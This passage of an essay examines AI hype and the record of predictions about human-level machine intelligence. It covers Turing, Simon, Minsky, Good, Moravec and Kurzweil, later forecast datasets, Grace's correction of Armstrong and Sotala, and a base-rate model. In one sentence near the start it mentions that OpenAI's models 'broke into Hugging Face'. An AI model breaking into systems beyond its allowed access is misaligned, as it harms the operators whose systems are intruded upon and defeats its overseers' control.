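One hard case is the sincere believer who turns out to be wrong. A member of the body that regulated xenotransplantation in Britain told Brown and Michael about a prominent scientist who was sure that genetically modified animals would solve the problem of rejection. The scientist talked as if clinical trials were a week away, and the regulator admitted that he and many colleagues hadn't expected it to take long either. If the scientist was sincere, he wasn't a hyper in Bareis's sense. The field still rose and fell, so it fits the idea of hype as a wave whatever he believed. For Intemann, whether he was hyping the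 technology would depend on what he could have known. If nobody had reason to expect more immune barriers, he made a reasonable mistake. But Brown reports that animal studies were giving poor results while supporters went on promising an unlimited supply of organs. Anyone who ignored those results was hyping the technology, even if they believed what they said.

The businessman of 1914 is the opposite case, because his promise came true. In Intemann's sense it was still hype, since his investors would have been paying for something that no physicist knew how to build. Musk provides a real example. He wrote three days after ChatGPT's release, "We are not far from dangerously strong AI." ChatGPT at that time could only write text, and much of it was wrong. Less than four years later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That gives Musk some credit as a forecaster, and it slightly raises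 the chance that he had good reasons he didn't mention. But his readers in 2022 had only his word and an unreliable chatbot, and nothing that happened in 2026 can change that. (He also never said what "not far" meant.)

A speaker can also mislead people with a true number. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. On September 3 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as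 it plays. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true only of the higher score.

Both scores are real, but the 62.7% is the one to use when comparing Astra with other models, while the 99.9% shows what Astra can do with the best available software. The lower score is already about twice what Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored in July. Quoting only the higher score in a comparison of models would be hype by omission, like the stories about injured athletes, because readers would credit the model with 37 percentage points that came from changing the harness. But a sceptic who quoted only the lower score to show what AI can't do would also mislead people. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is too sceptical, since no harness can play the games without a model.

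In each of these cases, a critic can call a claim hype before anyone knows how the technology turns out, because "hype" is a judgement about the claim and the evidence available at the time. A critic of Brockman's April 2026 prediction can argue from that month's evidence, without waiting for 2028. If AGI arrives on time, he may still have claimed more than he could support, and if it doesn't, his estimate may still have been sensible. If the critic is right, people should give Brockman's confidence less weight, but that wouldn't show that AGI is far away.

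## Predictions from 1950 to 2005 and what became of them

Brockman's deadline is still ahead, but most of the older ones have passed. The best-known early predictions come from Alan Turing, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. Turing was the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the digital computer, and Simon and Newell wrote some of the first AI programs. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil made their predictions later. People often repeat these predictions without their context, and at least one famous example may be made up. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the originals while helping the foundation Open Philanthropy judge how soon advanced AI might arrive.

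| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes, an average judge has at most a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person | About 2000 | Missed, but language models did it by 2025 |
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | Ten people make "a significant advance" towards machine intelligence | Summer 1956 | Too vague to mark |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed by 30 years |
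| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | Missed. A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but a person had proposed it |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | Hard to mark, because they didn't say which critics |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most theories in psychology are programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Missed, though computer models became common |
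| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work that people can | 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines may surpass people "within our lifetime" | Minsky died in 2016 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | An explosion in science, led by machines | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
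| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million computer matches the brain | 2010 | The computing power came early, the intelligence didn't come |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed on most readings |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machines match people, and a singularity follows | 2029 and 2045 | Open |

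### Turing's two forecasts

Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to say which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> would fool an average judge at least three times in ten after five minutes of questioning. He called this a conjecture, but it was more specific than most later predictions because it included a date, a time limit and a pass mark.

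No program could meet Turing's pass mark in 2000. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran his imitation game with 284 students and paid online participants. Each judge talked to a person and a program side by side for five minutes. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who uses internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. When it had no such instructions, they picked it 36% of the time, which was still enough to pass.

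GPT-4 had already come close to this in an easier game, where the judge talks to only one partner. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games with its best instructions. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 54%, while real people managed only 67%. But when other researchers tried older language models in the full game, judges caught them more than 90% of the time. On this evidence, Turing's fifty-year forecast came true about 25 years late.

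Turing's 30% pass mark is easier to reach than it looks. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, fooled the 2025 judges in 23% of its games, and in 27% of those with online participants. Most judges made small talk, but the few who said something strange to see how their partners would react were better at spotting the machine. A score of 30% therefore depends as much on the judges as on the machine. Turing's hardware estimate was also much further off than his date. LLaMa-3.1-405B, the other model that did well, has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up more than 6,000 times the storage he allowed.

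IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. In a 1952 BBC discussion, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. In 1950 he had forecast success by about 2000, but in a shorter and easier test that didn't require a perfect imitation of a person. The 1952 forecast would be wrong only if a machine passed the harder test before 2052, and five minutes of small talk don't show that one has.

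Turing also expected that by 2000 people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", but in 2026 people still dispute whether machines think.

### Ten people and ten years

In the Dartmouth proposal, Minsky, John McCarthy, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed that ten people spend two months working out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could solve and improve themselves. They promised a significant advance on one or more of these, though the proposal has a reputation for promising to solve AI in one summer.

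*AI prediction case study 1* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2013) calls the Dartmouth proposal's predictions "very wrong", since every task turned out much harder than claimed. That is a fair judgement of the organisers' hopes, as McCarthy said fifty years later that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations and that "AI is harder than we thought". It is less fair to the written proposal, which also included the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Today's language models use language well without such a description, because they learn from examples. The proposal was therefore wrong mainly about how, and how fast, machines would come to do these things.

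On November 14, 1957, Simon told a banquet of operations researchers, who use mathematics to help run organisations, that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years. Simon and Newell thought that heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer, would let computers handle problems that nobody could reduce to a formula, such as drafting a policy on sick leave.

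Extracts from the talk on the blog Conversable Economist show that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had little evidence for their predictions. One program had learned to tell an A from an O. Another, which they had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems. Other computers were designing small electric motors, playing "a pretty fair game of checkers" and learning the rudiments of chess. Simon admitted in the talk that successful examples were "still very few". It took forty years and vastly faster machines before a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

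Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, objected within months. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, he thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what those words mean for a machine. His letter to the journal, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), also offered forecasters an ironic "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. Negative predictions do put a forecaster's reputation at more risk, because a single win permanently discredits the claim that a computer will never be chess champion, while someone who predicted a win "within ten years" can still claim foresight if it comes thirty years late.

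The year after Deep Blue's victory, Simon wrote in an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998) that his predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons. He had been right that computers would master chess, but each prediction included the words "within ten years", and none had clearly come true by 1967.

### "Any work that a man can do"

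In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the next sentence, he said that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of open-ended problem and serving customers face to face. He expected people to do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the systems that did it. The first sentence is his most quoted, and people often quote it as if he had expected machines to replace everyone. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well".

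Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting anything like HLMI. By the usual definition he wasn't, because HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers as well as better. But he did predict that machines would be capable of any human job by 1980, and that prediction failed. The context shows only that he wasn't predicting that nobody would have work. Because of comparative advantage, machines could be capable of every job while people kept the ones where the machines' lead was smallest, just as a manager who types faster than her secretary should still leave him the typing if her lead at managing is larger.

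Langlois himself predicted that, for economic reasons, it would continue to make sense to build machines that are "idiots-savants", very good at one well-defined task. That seemed sensible in 2002 but looks mistaken now that people use one language model to translate, write programs and draft letters.

Good changed his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that an artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, if people managed it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 and a cost of around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. His estimated wait had grown from 20 years in 1959 to 24 in 1970, which fits the common complaint that AI is always twenty years away. But he gave up the 1978 date eight years before it fell due, which looks more like honest revision than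 like escaping a deadline, although the new date was still too early.

In 1961 Minsky said only that machines "may" surpass people. In 1967 he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines.

The prediction that people most often attribute to Minsky may not be his. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky had told him a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it when the article appeared, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Darrach certainly got other things wrong. He misspelled the name of his main subject, the Stanford robot Shakey, and called Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although it could barely get down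 a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the researchers never demonstrated anything for him, because they were changing computers during his visits.

That is reason enough not to use the *Life* quotation as evidence, though Minsky's memory may also be unreliable. He recalled agreeing with McCarthy's quip that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no version of the quip from before 1977. Sceptics can instead cite the 1967 prediction, which Minsky published under his own name.

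### What their colleagues expected

Most early publications on AI contain no dates at all, so a list of famous predictions makes the field look more optimistic than it may have been. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

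The first group had been proved wrong by 1992. The second group's deadline passed in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and few people would say that its first version had the intelligence of an adult. The largest group has done best. Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident people were, and they had already seen several disappointments by 1972, so the survey can't show what they would have answered in 1960. It does show that Minsky's colleagues were mostly more cautious in 1972 than he had been in 1967.

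Some researchers were cautious from the start. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He was more interested in the years before that, when people would set the goals and computers would do the routine work. He suggested this partnership would last 15 years but said it could be 10 or 500. His description fits how people used computers for the rest of the century much better than Simon's does.

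### Why the optimists were wrong

Many of the first AI researchers thought a program that played great chess would have to contain the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, which they could then apply elsewhere. Feigenbaum and McCorduck, who described this belief in their 1983 book, remarked that somebody should have noticed all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional. Deep Blue eventually beat the world champion by examining around 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess.

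The optimists also took success on small problems as a first step towards large ones. If a program has ten options at every step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences, and even a slow computer can check them all. A 20-step problem has 10<sup>20</sup>, and a computer that checks a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. This growth in the number of sequences is called the "combinatorial explosion". Heuristics let a program skip many sequences, but the heuristics of the 1960s didn't let it skip enough. A 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, calls the belief that a simple working system is the first step to a practical, intelligent machine the "first-step fallacy".

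Another mistake was to assume that a task's difficulty for people predicts its difficulty for machines. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, so there was little reason to expect ordinary English to be harder. Ordinary English did prove harder, as did seeing and walking, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. Good came close to recognising it in 1962, when he suggested that the hardest part might be to match the intelligence of a small lizard, which can't play draughts at all. He thought that a machine as intelligent as a human baby would then follow at many times the cost, and a baby Newton for only slightly more. The lizard was a better starting point than chess, but Good's predicted date was no better.

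They also had far too little computing power, and nobody knew how much they needed. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it possible. A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) argues that the Dartmouth proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available in 1955, because the researchers who wrote it knew more about computers than almost anyone. It also argues that they should have shown more humility about which parts would be hard, since they had no experience of building an intelligent machine.

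### What the critics saw

John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, said at a panel discussion in 1961 that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his picture of them was static and already partly obsolete. Minsky offered to bet that a 704 could eventually read print faster than a person. Pierce noticed that the bets had no date and asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" McCarthy was right that computers would change enormously.

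Shannon, who was on the same panel, was by then more cautious than his Dartmouth co-authors. He suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, one that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and whose individual components had no easily described job. This fairly describes the neural networks that now do both tasks. But in 1963 he expected no spectacular results from imitating the brain's networks within "the next decade or two", partly because the largest simulations had a few thousand cells and the brain has billions. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He was right about the pace and gave good reasons, but he was too optimistic in expecting remarkable advances from heuristic programming.

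Critics who argued from pure logic did worse. The librarian Mortimer Taube claimed in 1961 that Gödel's theorem rules out machine intelligence. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, and Taube thought that people escape this limit. Turing had already pointed out in 1950 that nobody had proved this. The argument also can't be used to predict which practical tasks a machine would fail at, so although Taube was right to doubt rapid progress, his argument didn't support that doubt.

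The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most important early critique, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", for RAND in 1965. He noticed that work on AI kept repeating a cycle of early success, excitement, unexpected difficulty and stalling. His explanation was that people use context to settle what an ambiguous sentence means and recognise objects without consciously checking a list of features, and the programs of the time could do neither. "The box was in the pen", an example from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, makes sense only to someone who knows that a box can fit inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen.

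Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". In *AI prediction case study 2* (2013), Armstrong and colleagues agree but also show where Dreyfus went too far. He wrote that the boundary of what computers could do might be near, that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people should think about "non-digital automata". Language models run on ordinary digital computers and handle ambiguous sentences well. Dreyfus hadn't foreseen that researchers would find other ways to program the same kind of machine. Muehlhauser defends him by arguing that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with 1960s methods. If so, Dreyfus was right about those methods but had no argument against others.

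A commenter on the case study compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock, objecting that he answered "never" to everything and was bound to be right for a while. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also got the reasons right. Armstrong's argument is better, because someone who just says "never" to everything can't predict that programs will fail on context and ambiguity in particular. But Dreyfus couldn't predict how long the problem would last just from knowing why the methods of 1965 would stall.

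It would have been hard to know in 1965 that Hubert Dreyfus deserved a hearing, because he was an outsider contradicting the experts, and most outsiders who do that are wrong. Muehlhauser guesses that with fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to the optimists, he himself might have believed Simon and Minsky, and that after 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't be sure, since he knows how the predictions turned out.

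### The first winter, and expert systems

Funders began losing patience in the mid-1960s. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text or was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks have severe limits, and funding for neural networks almost disappeared afterward. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI had not delivered the impact its researchers had promised, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion. The government then stopped funding AI research at all but two universities. DARPA cut its spending on AI at about the same time.

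Many histories date the first AI winter from these cuts, but some people in the field saw growth in the same period. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, describes 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", and the computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that the AI laboratory at MIT was growing explosively when he visited in 1974. A winter is poor evidence that a method can't work. Lighthill was right about the programs he reviewed, but neural networks, which funders had abandoned before he wrote, later became the most successful approach to AI.

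After 1973 few experts said they would soon see human-level machines, and the next boom was mainly about expert systems, programs that used rules taken from human specialists. A typical rule might be "if the order includes this disk drive, add that cable", and the program applied one rule after another until it reached an answer. The first commercial success, R1, checked orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company about $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions of dollars in 1988.

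Some of the talk was grander, such as the promises around Japan's Fifth Generation. The 1982 *Fortune* article opens with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough to "genuine intelligence", but most of it describes how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. It quotes Patrick Winston of MIT, who feared that romantic expectations would lead to great disappointment, "as happened before". Two years later the magazine reported that Minsky and fellow researcher Roger Schank thought the new systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

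AI researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel discussion, near the height of the boom. Drew McDermott, who chaired it, described a "deep unease" among colleagues with more than about four years in the field, who worried that expectations were too high. He urged them to prevent a winter by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

The winter began about three years later, in 1987, when the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI programs, collapsed because ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Companies also found that expert systems failed on cases their rules didn't cover, and that somebody had to keep rewriting the rules as products changed. Many AI firms closed, and DARPA cut its AI budget again. Customers were disappointed, but hardly any of them had bought these products expecting human-level intelligence,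 and few people had promised it, so the second winter was not another failed prediction of AGI.

### Counting calculations

Muehlhauser found only three forecasts of human-level machines made between 1971 and 1992 in a collection of published forecasts that he warns is incomplete. Two were by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three had little to do with expert systems and instead extended the trend in computing power to the point where it would match the estimated computing power of the brain.

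In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a computer would need about ten trillion calculations a second to match a human brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. He was too cautious about both. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of about that speed in 2003 for a little over $5 million, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card was as fast. Neither machine was intelligent, though. Moravec had extrapolated hardware well but assumed that suitable programs would be ready at the same time. He had also estimated only the computation needed to run a mind, and today's models need far more computation to train than to answer a question.

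Vinge's 1993 essay relied on the same trend. He wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Nobody had created it by 2023. His outer limit of 2030 is a fairer test, because the thirty-year claim would be almost impossible to disprove if it included means that nobody had used yet.

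Kurzweil combined biological evolution, technology and computing into a single law of acceleration, with Moore's law as a key part of the evidence. When Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to mark the predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the results were "surprisingly good", but Kurzweil's own marking was very inaccurate. The good results are mostly evidence that he understood where computers and gadgets were going. His date for human-level machines depends on the further step that Moravec got wrong, and a forecaster who marks his own work badly will find it hard to learn from his misses. Unlike Good, Kurzweil hasn't moved his date, which he gave as 2029 in 1999 and repeated in 2024.

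## Whether past failures count against present predictions

Many people draw a general lesson from the missed dates of the twentieth century, and Muehlhauser studied the old forecasts partly to find out whether they were right to. Their argument goes like this:

1. Past predictions that human-level machine intelligence was near have failed.
2. Present predictions are of the same kind.
3. So present predictions will probably fail too.

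Past predictions did fail, but that is less informative than it seems. Until somebody builds the machine, every predicted date that passes is a failure, however carefully the forecaster chose it. By the end of 1996, every date for a computer chess champion that had come due had also failed, and Deep Blue beat the world champion the following year. A sceptic who had said "not this year" every January from 1958 would have been right 39 times in a row, but nothing in that record would have indicated that 1997 would be different.

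The failed predictions also came from only part of the field, as Michie's 1972 survey showed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise attributes most of the early hype to a few prominent people.

### What the collected predictions look like

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Ninety-five of them gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Few were as precise as "a 50% chance by 2040", so Armstrong turned each one into a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range.

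Predictions most often put machine intelligence about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. One common explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work sound important and far enough off that nobody will catch the mistake during her career. The numbers fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that forecasters had no idea and picked a round number.

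Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the suspicion that people date the arrival of AI to just before their own deaths so that the technology can save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. About ten would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of it. If the law held, older people would also predict much shorter waits, but when the research project AI Impacts later checked its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. Geraci may still be right that some believers hope to escape death through machines, but that hope doesn't seem to determine the dates they predict.

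All these results depend on how someone interprets vague statements. Armstrong's method can assign dates fifty years apart to predictions that AI will come "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", although the people making them probably mean much the same thing. AI Impacts interpreted the statements differently. It also removed surveys, duplicates, repeated predictions by one person within ten years and statements that weren't about general intelligence, and added some predictions that the first search had missed, leaving 65 predictions. The median date moved from 2030 to 2037, mostly because of the different interpretation.

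Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by who had made them. Five came from the first AI researchers, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists such as SL4, and 23 came from people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser lists a further 29 as "other", which would bring the total to 75. That figure should probably be 19, because he also says the three named groups made about 70% of the forecasts, and their combined 46 is 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75.

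Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg. But he published most of the interviews on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and MIRI paid for the search. The searchers seem to have found predictions that were easy for them to find. AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), so the 65 are about 5% of that number.

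People who volunteer a date in public also tend to give an earlier one than people who answer a survey. When AI Impacts compared similar groups, about half of the surveys had later medians than the public statements, typically by around a decade, and the rest roughly agreed with them. This makes sense, because someone who thinks AI is a century away has little reason to announce it. More recent surveys are a better guide to opinion in the field. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and checked for bias in who took part. The old record therefore bears more directly on a date that a company head volunteers on a podcast than on the survey's median answer.

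### The misread column

The best-known finding from the 2012 paper is that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that it rests on a mistake. She explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published spreadsheet has no column identifying experts, but one of its eight columns on how each person arrived at a prediction is headed "expert authority". In that column, 62 predictions are marked, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper, and Sotala agreed that the paper had probably counted these as the experts' predictions.

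The comparison was therefore between predictions that rested on unexplained expert judgement and predictions that rested on anything else, such as a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber all have predictions in both groups. Those counted as experts included the journalist Darrach but not the AI researcher Marcus Hutter.

Grace didn't have time to sort everyone into experts and non-experts and repeat the test. She offered a division into four groups instead, which Armstrong used to calculate the percentages below. The median dates come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and cover only predictions made since 2000.

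| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups clearly differ, but they are tiny. The percentages match groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 13% for "others" one person.

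Grace's correction removes a reason to think that experts have no special knowledge, but it doesn't show that they have any. People who specialise in AGI may expect it sooner because they understand it better, or they may have chosen the subject because they already expected it soon. Nobody can tell from past predictions which explanation is right, since most of the predicted dates haven't arrived.

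One of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments still holds after the correction. They pointed out that expert predictions often lie fifty years apart, and two people who disagree by fifty years can't both be nearly right. The table still shows gaps this large. About a quarter of the ordinary AI researchers expected AI within 10 to 25 years, and almost as many expected it to take more than 75. Such disagreement is a reason to be less sure of any date, early or late. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that forecasters should greatly widen their uncertainty, not that AI is far away.

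*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the mistaken finding as evidence of forecasters' "underwhelming track record", nine years after Grace's post corrected it.

### Comparing the failures with the rest

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the rest. The two sets looked alike and had similar clusters, so the researchers inferred that recent predictions probably suffer from the same errors as the failed ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this inference is flawed.

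Suppose that in 1980 one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30, and that three more people do the same in 1990 and three more in 2000. By 2010, all three of the 10-year predictions have failed, along with two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were. Short forecasts make up a larger share of the failures because they come due sooner, even though the mix of predictions was the same each decade.

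So if people keep predicting in the same way, the failures should look different from the whole set of predictions. In this example, the two would match only if the people of 2010 predicted quite differently from their predecessors. For instance, if six said 10 years, three said 20 and none said 30, the totals would be nine, six and three, the same proportions as among the failures. The similarity that Armstrong and Sotala noticed is therefore, if anything, evidence that newer forecasters differed from older ones. It is weak evidence either way, because they compared 15 failures with the rest by eye.

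It is better to compare old predictions with new ones directly, whether or not the old ones have failed. AI Impacts did this for predictions made before and after 2000 and found that both groups predicted similar waits. The two distributions never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic. All six gave a wait below the overall median of 30 years, which has about a 1.6% probability of happening by chance, the same as tossing six heads in a row. But six quotable people are a poor sample of opinion at the time. The researchers in Michie's survey gave a median wait of about fifty years, longer than in most modern surveys.

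### What makes two predictions the same kind

The similarity between predictions made before and after 2000 gives some support to the second premise, but there are better reasons to accept it. Mitchell (2021) argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that AI keeps going through booms and winters because researchers keep making the same mistakes about intelligence. Two of these mistakes, the first-step fallacy and the neglect of Moravec's paradox, had already misled the pioneers. Researchers also describe programs with words such as "understand", which overstate what the programs do, and assume that a mind needs no body. If today's forecasters make the same mistakes, their predictions share a cause of failure with the old ones, which supports the premise much more strongly than the fact that both put machine intelligence about twenty years away.

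Mitchell listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as things that had turned out much harder than people expected. Housekeeping robots are still a good example, but ChatGPT appeared the year after she wrote. She was right that conversation had taken decades longer than the pioneers thought, but her readers could infer little from that delay about how much longer they would have to wait.

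In *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, Chauvet (2018) claims that AI has repeated a cycle of success, criticism and stagnation "almost to the clock" every thirty years since 1958. Sixty years cover only two such cycles, too few to establish a pattern. The two AI winters also began only about 14 years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala give a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on history. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face the same kind of task repeatedly, can break it into parts and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster, for example, finds out the next day. Someone predicting the first AGI is judging an event that will happen only once, and may wait decades for the answer. Simon had this problem in 1957 and Brockman has it now, although people making such forecasts can reduce it by also making smaller predictions that can be checked sooner.

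They also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that people know how to do and only have to finish. Video game companies often announce release dates that are too early, but seldom ridiculously so, because they have made games before. Insight is an idea that nobody has had yet, and mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Moravec treated the whole job as grind when he used the growth of computing power to predict when AI would arrive. A present forecast that extends a curve is the same kind of prediction as Moravec's if its author just assumes that no new idea is needed, but not if she can show it.

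The old joke that AGI is always twenty years away no longer describes current predictions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that several groups of forecasters have shortened their estimates, and that the heads of AI companies now speak of two to five years. They could be responding to evidence or following a new fashion.

### Counting years of failure

Even if present predictions are exactly like the old ones, we still need to estimate how likely they are to fail, and a base rate can help. The simplest way to get one is to treat every year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or doesn't, with the same unknown chance each time. The research organisation Epoch AI explains the model this way in its guide to a report by Tom Davidson.

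Suppose that before anyone had tried, a forecaster put the chance of success in the first year at 1 in *N*. Each year of failure suggests that the problem is harder than she thought. In the standard version of the model, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in (*N* + *n*) after *n* failed years. If she started at 1 in 100, she is at 1 in 170 after seventy years of failure.

To get the chance of success within the next *m* years, she multiplies together the chances of failing in each of them. The chance of failing next year is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*), the chance of failing again the year after is (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1), and so on. Each top line cancels the bottom line before it. What remains is (*N* − 1 + *n*)/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*), and subtracting this from one gives the chance of at least one success:

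*m* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

With *N* at 100, the chance of success in the first ten years is 10/109, or 9.2%. After seventy failures, roughly the number since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the chance for the next ten years is 10/179, or 5.6%, which is about two-fifths lower. Other starting points give very different results.

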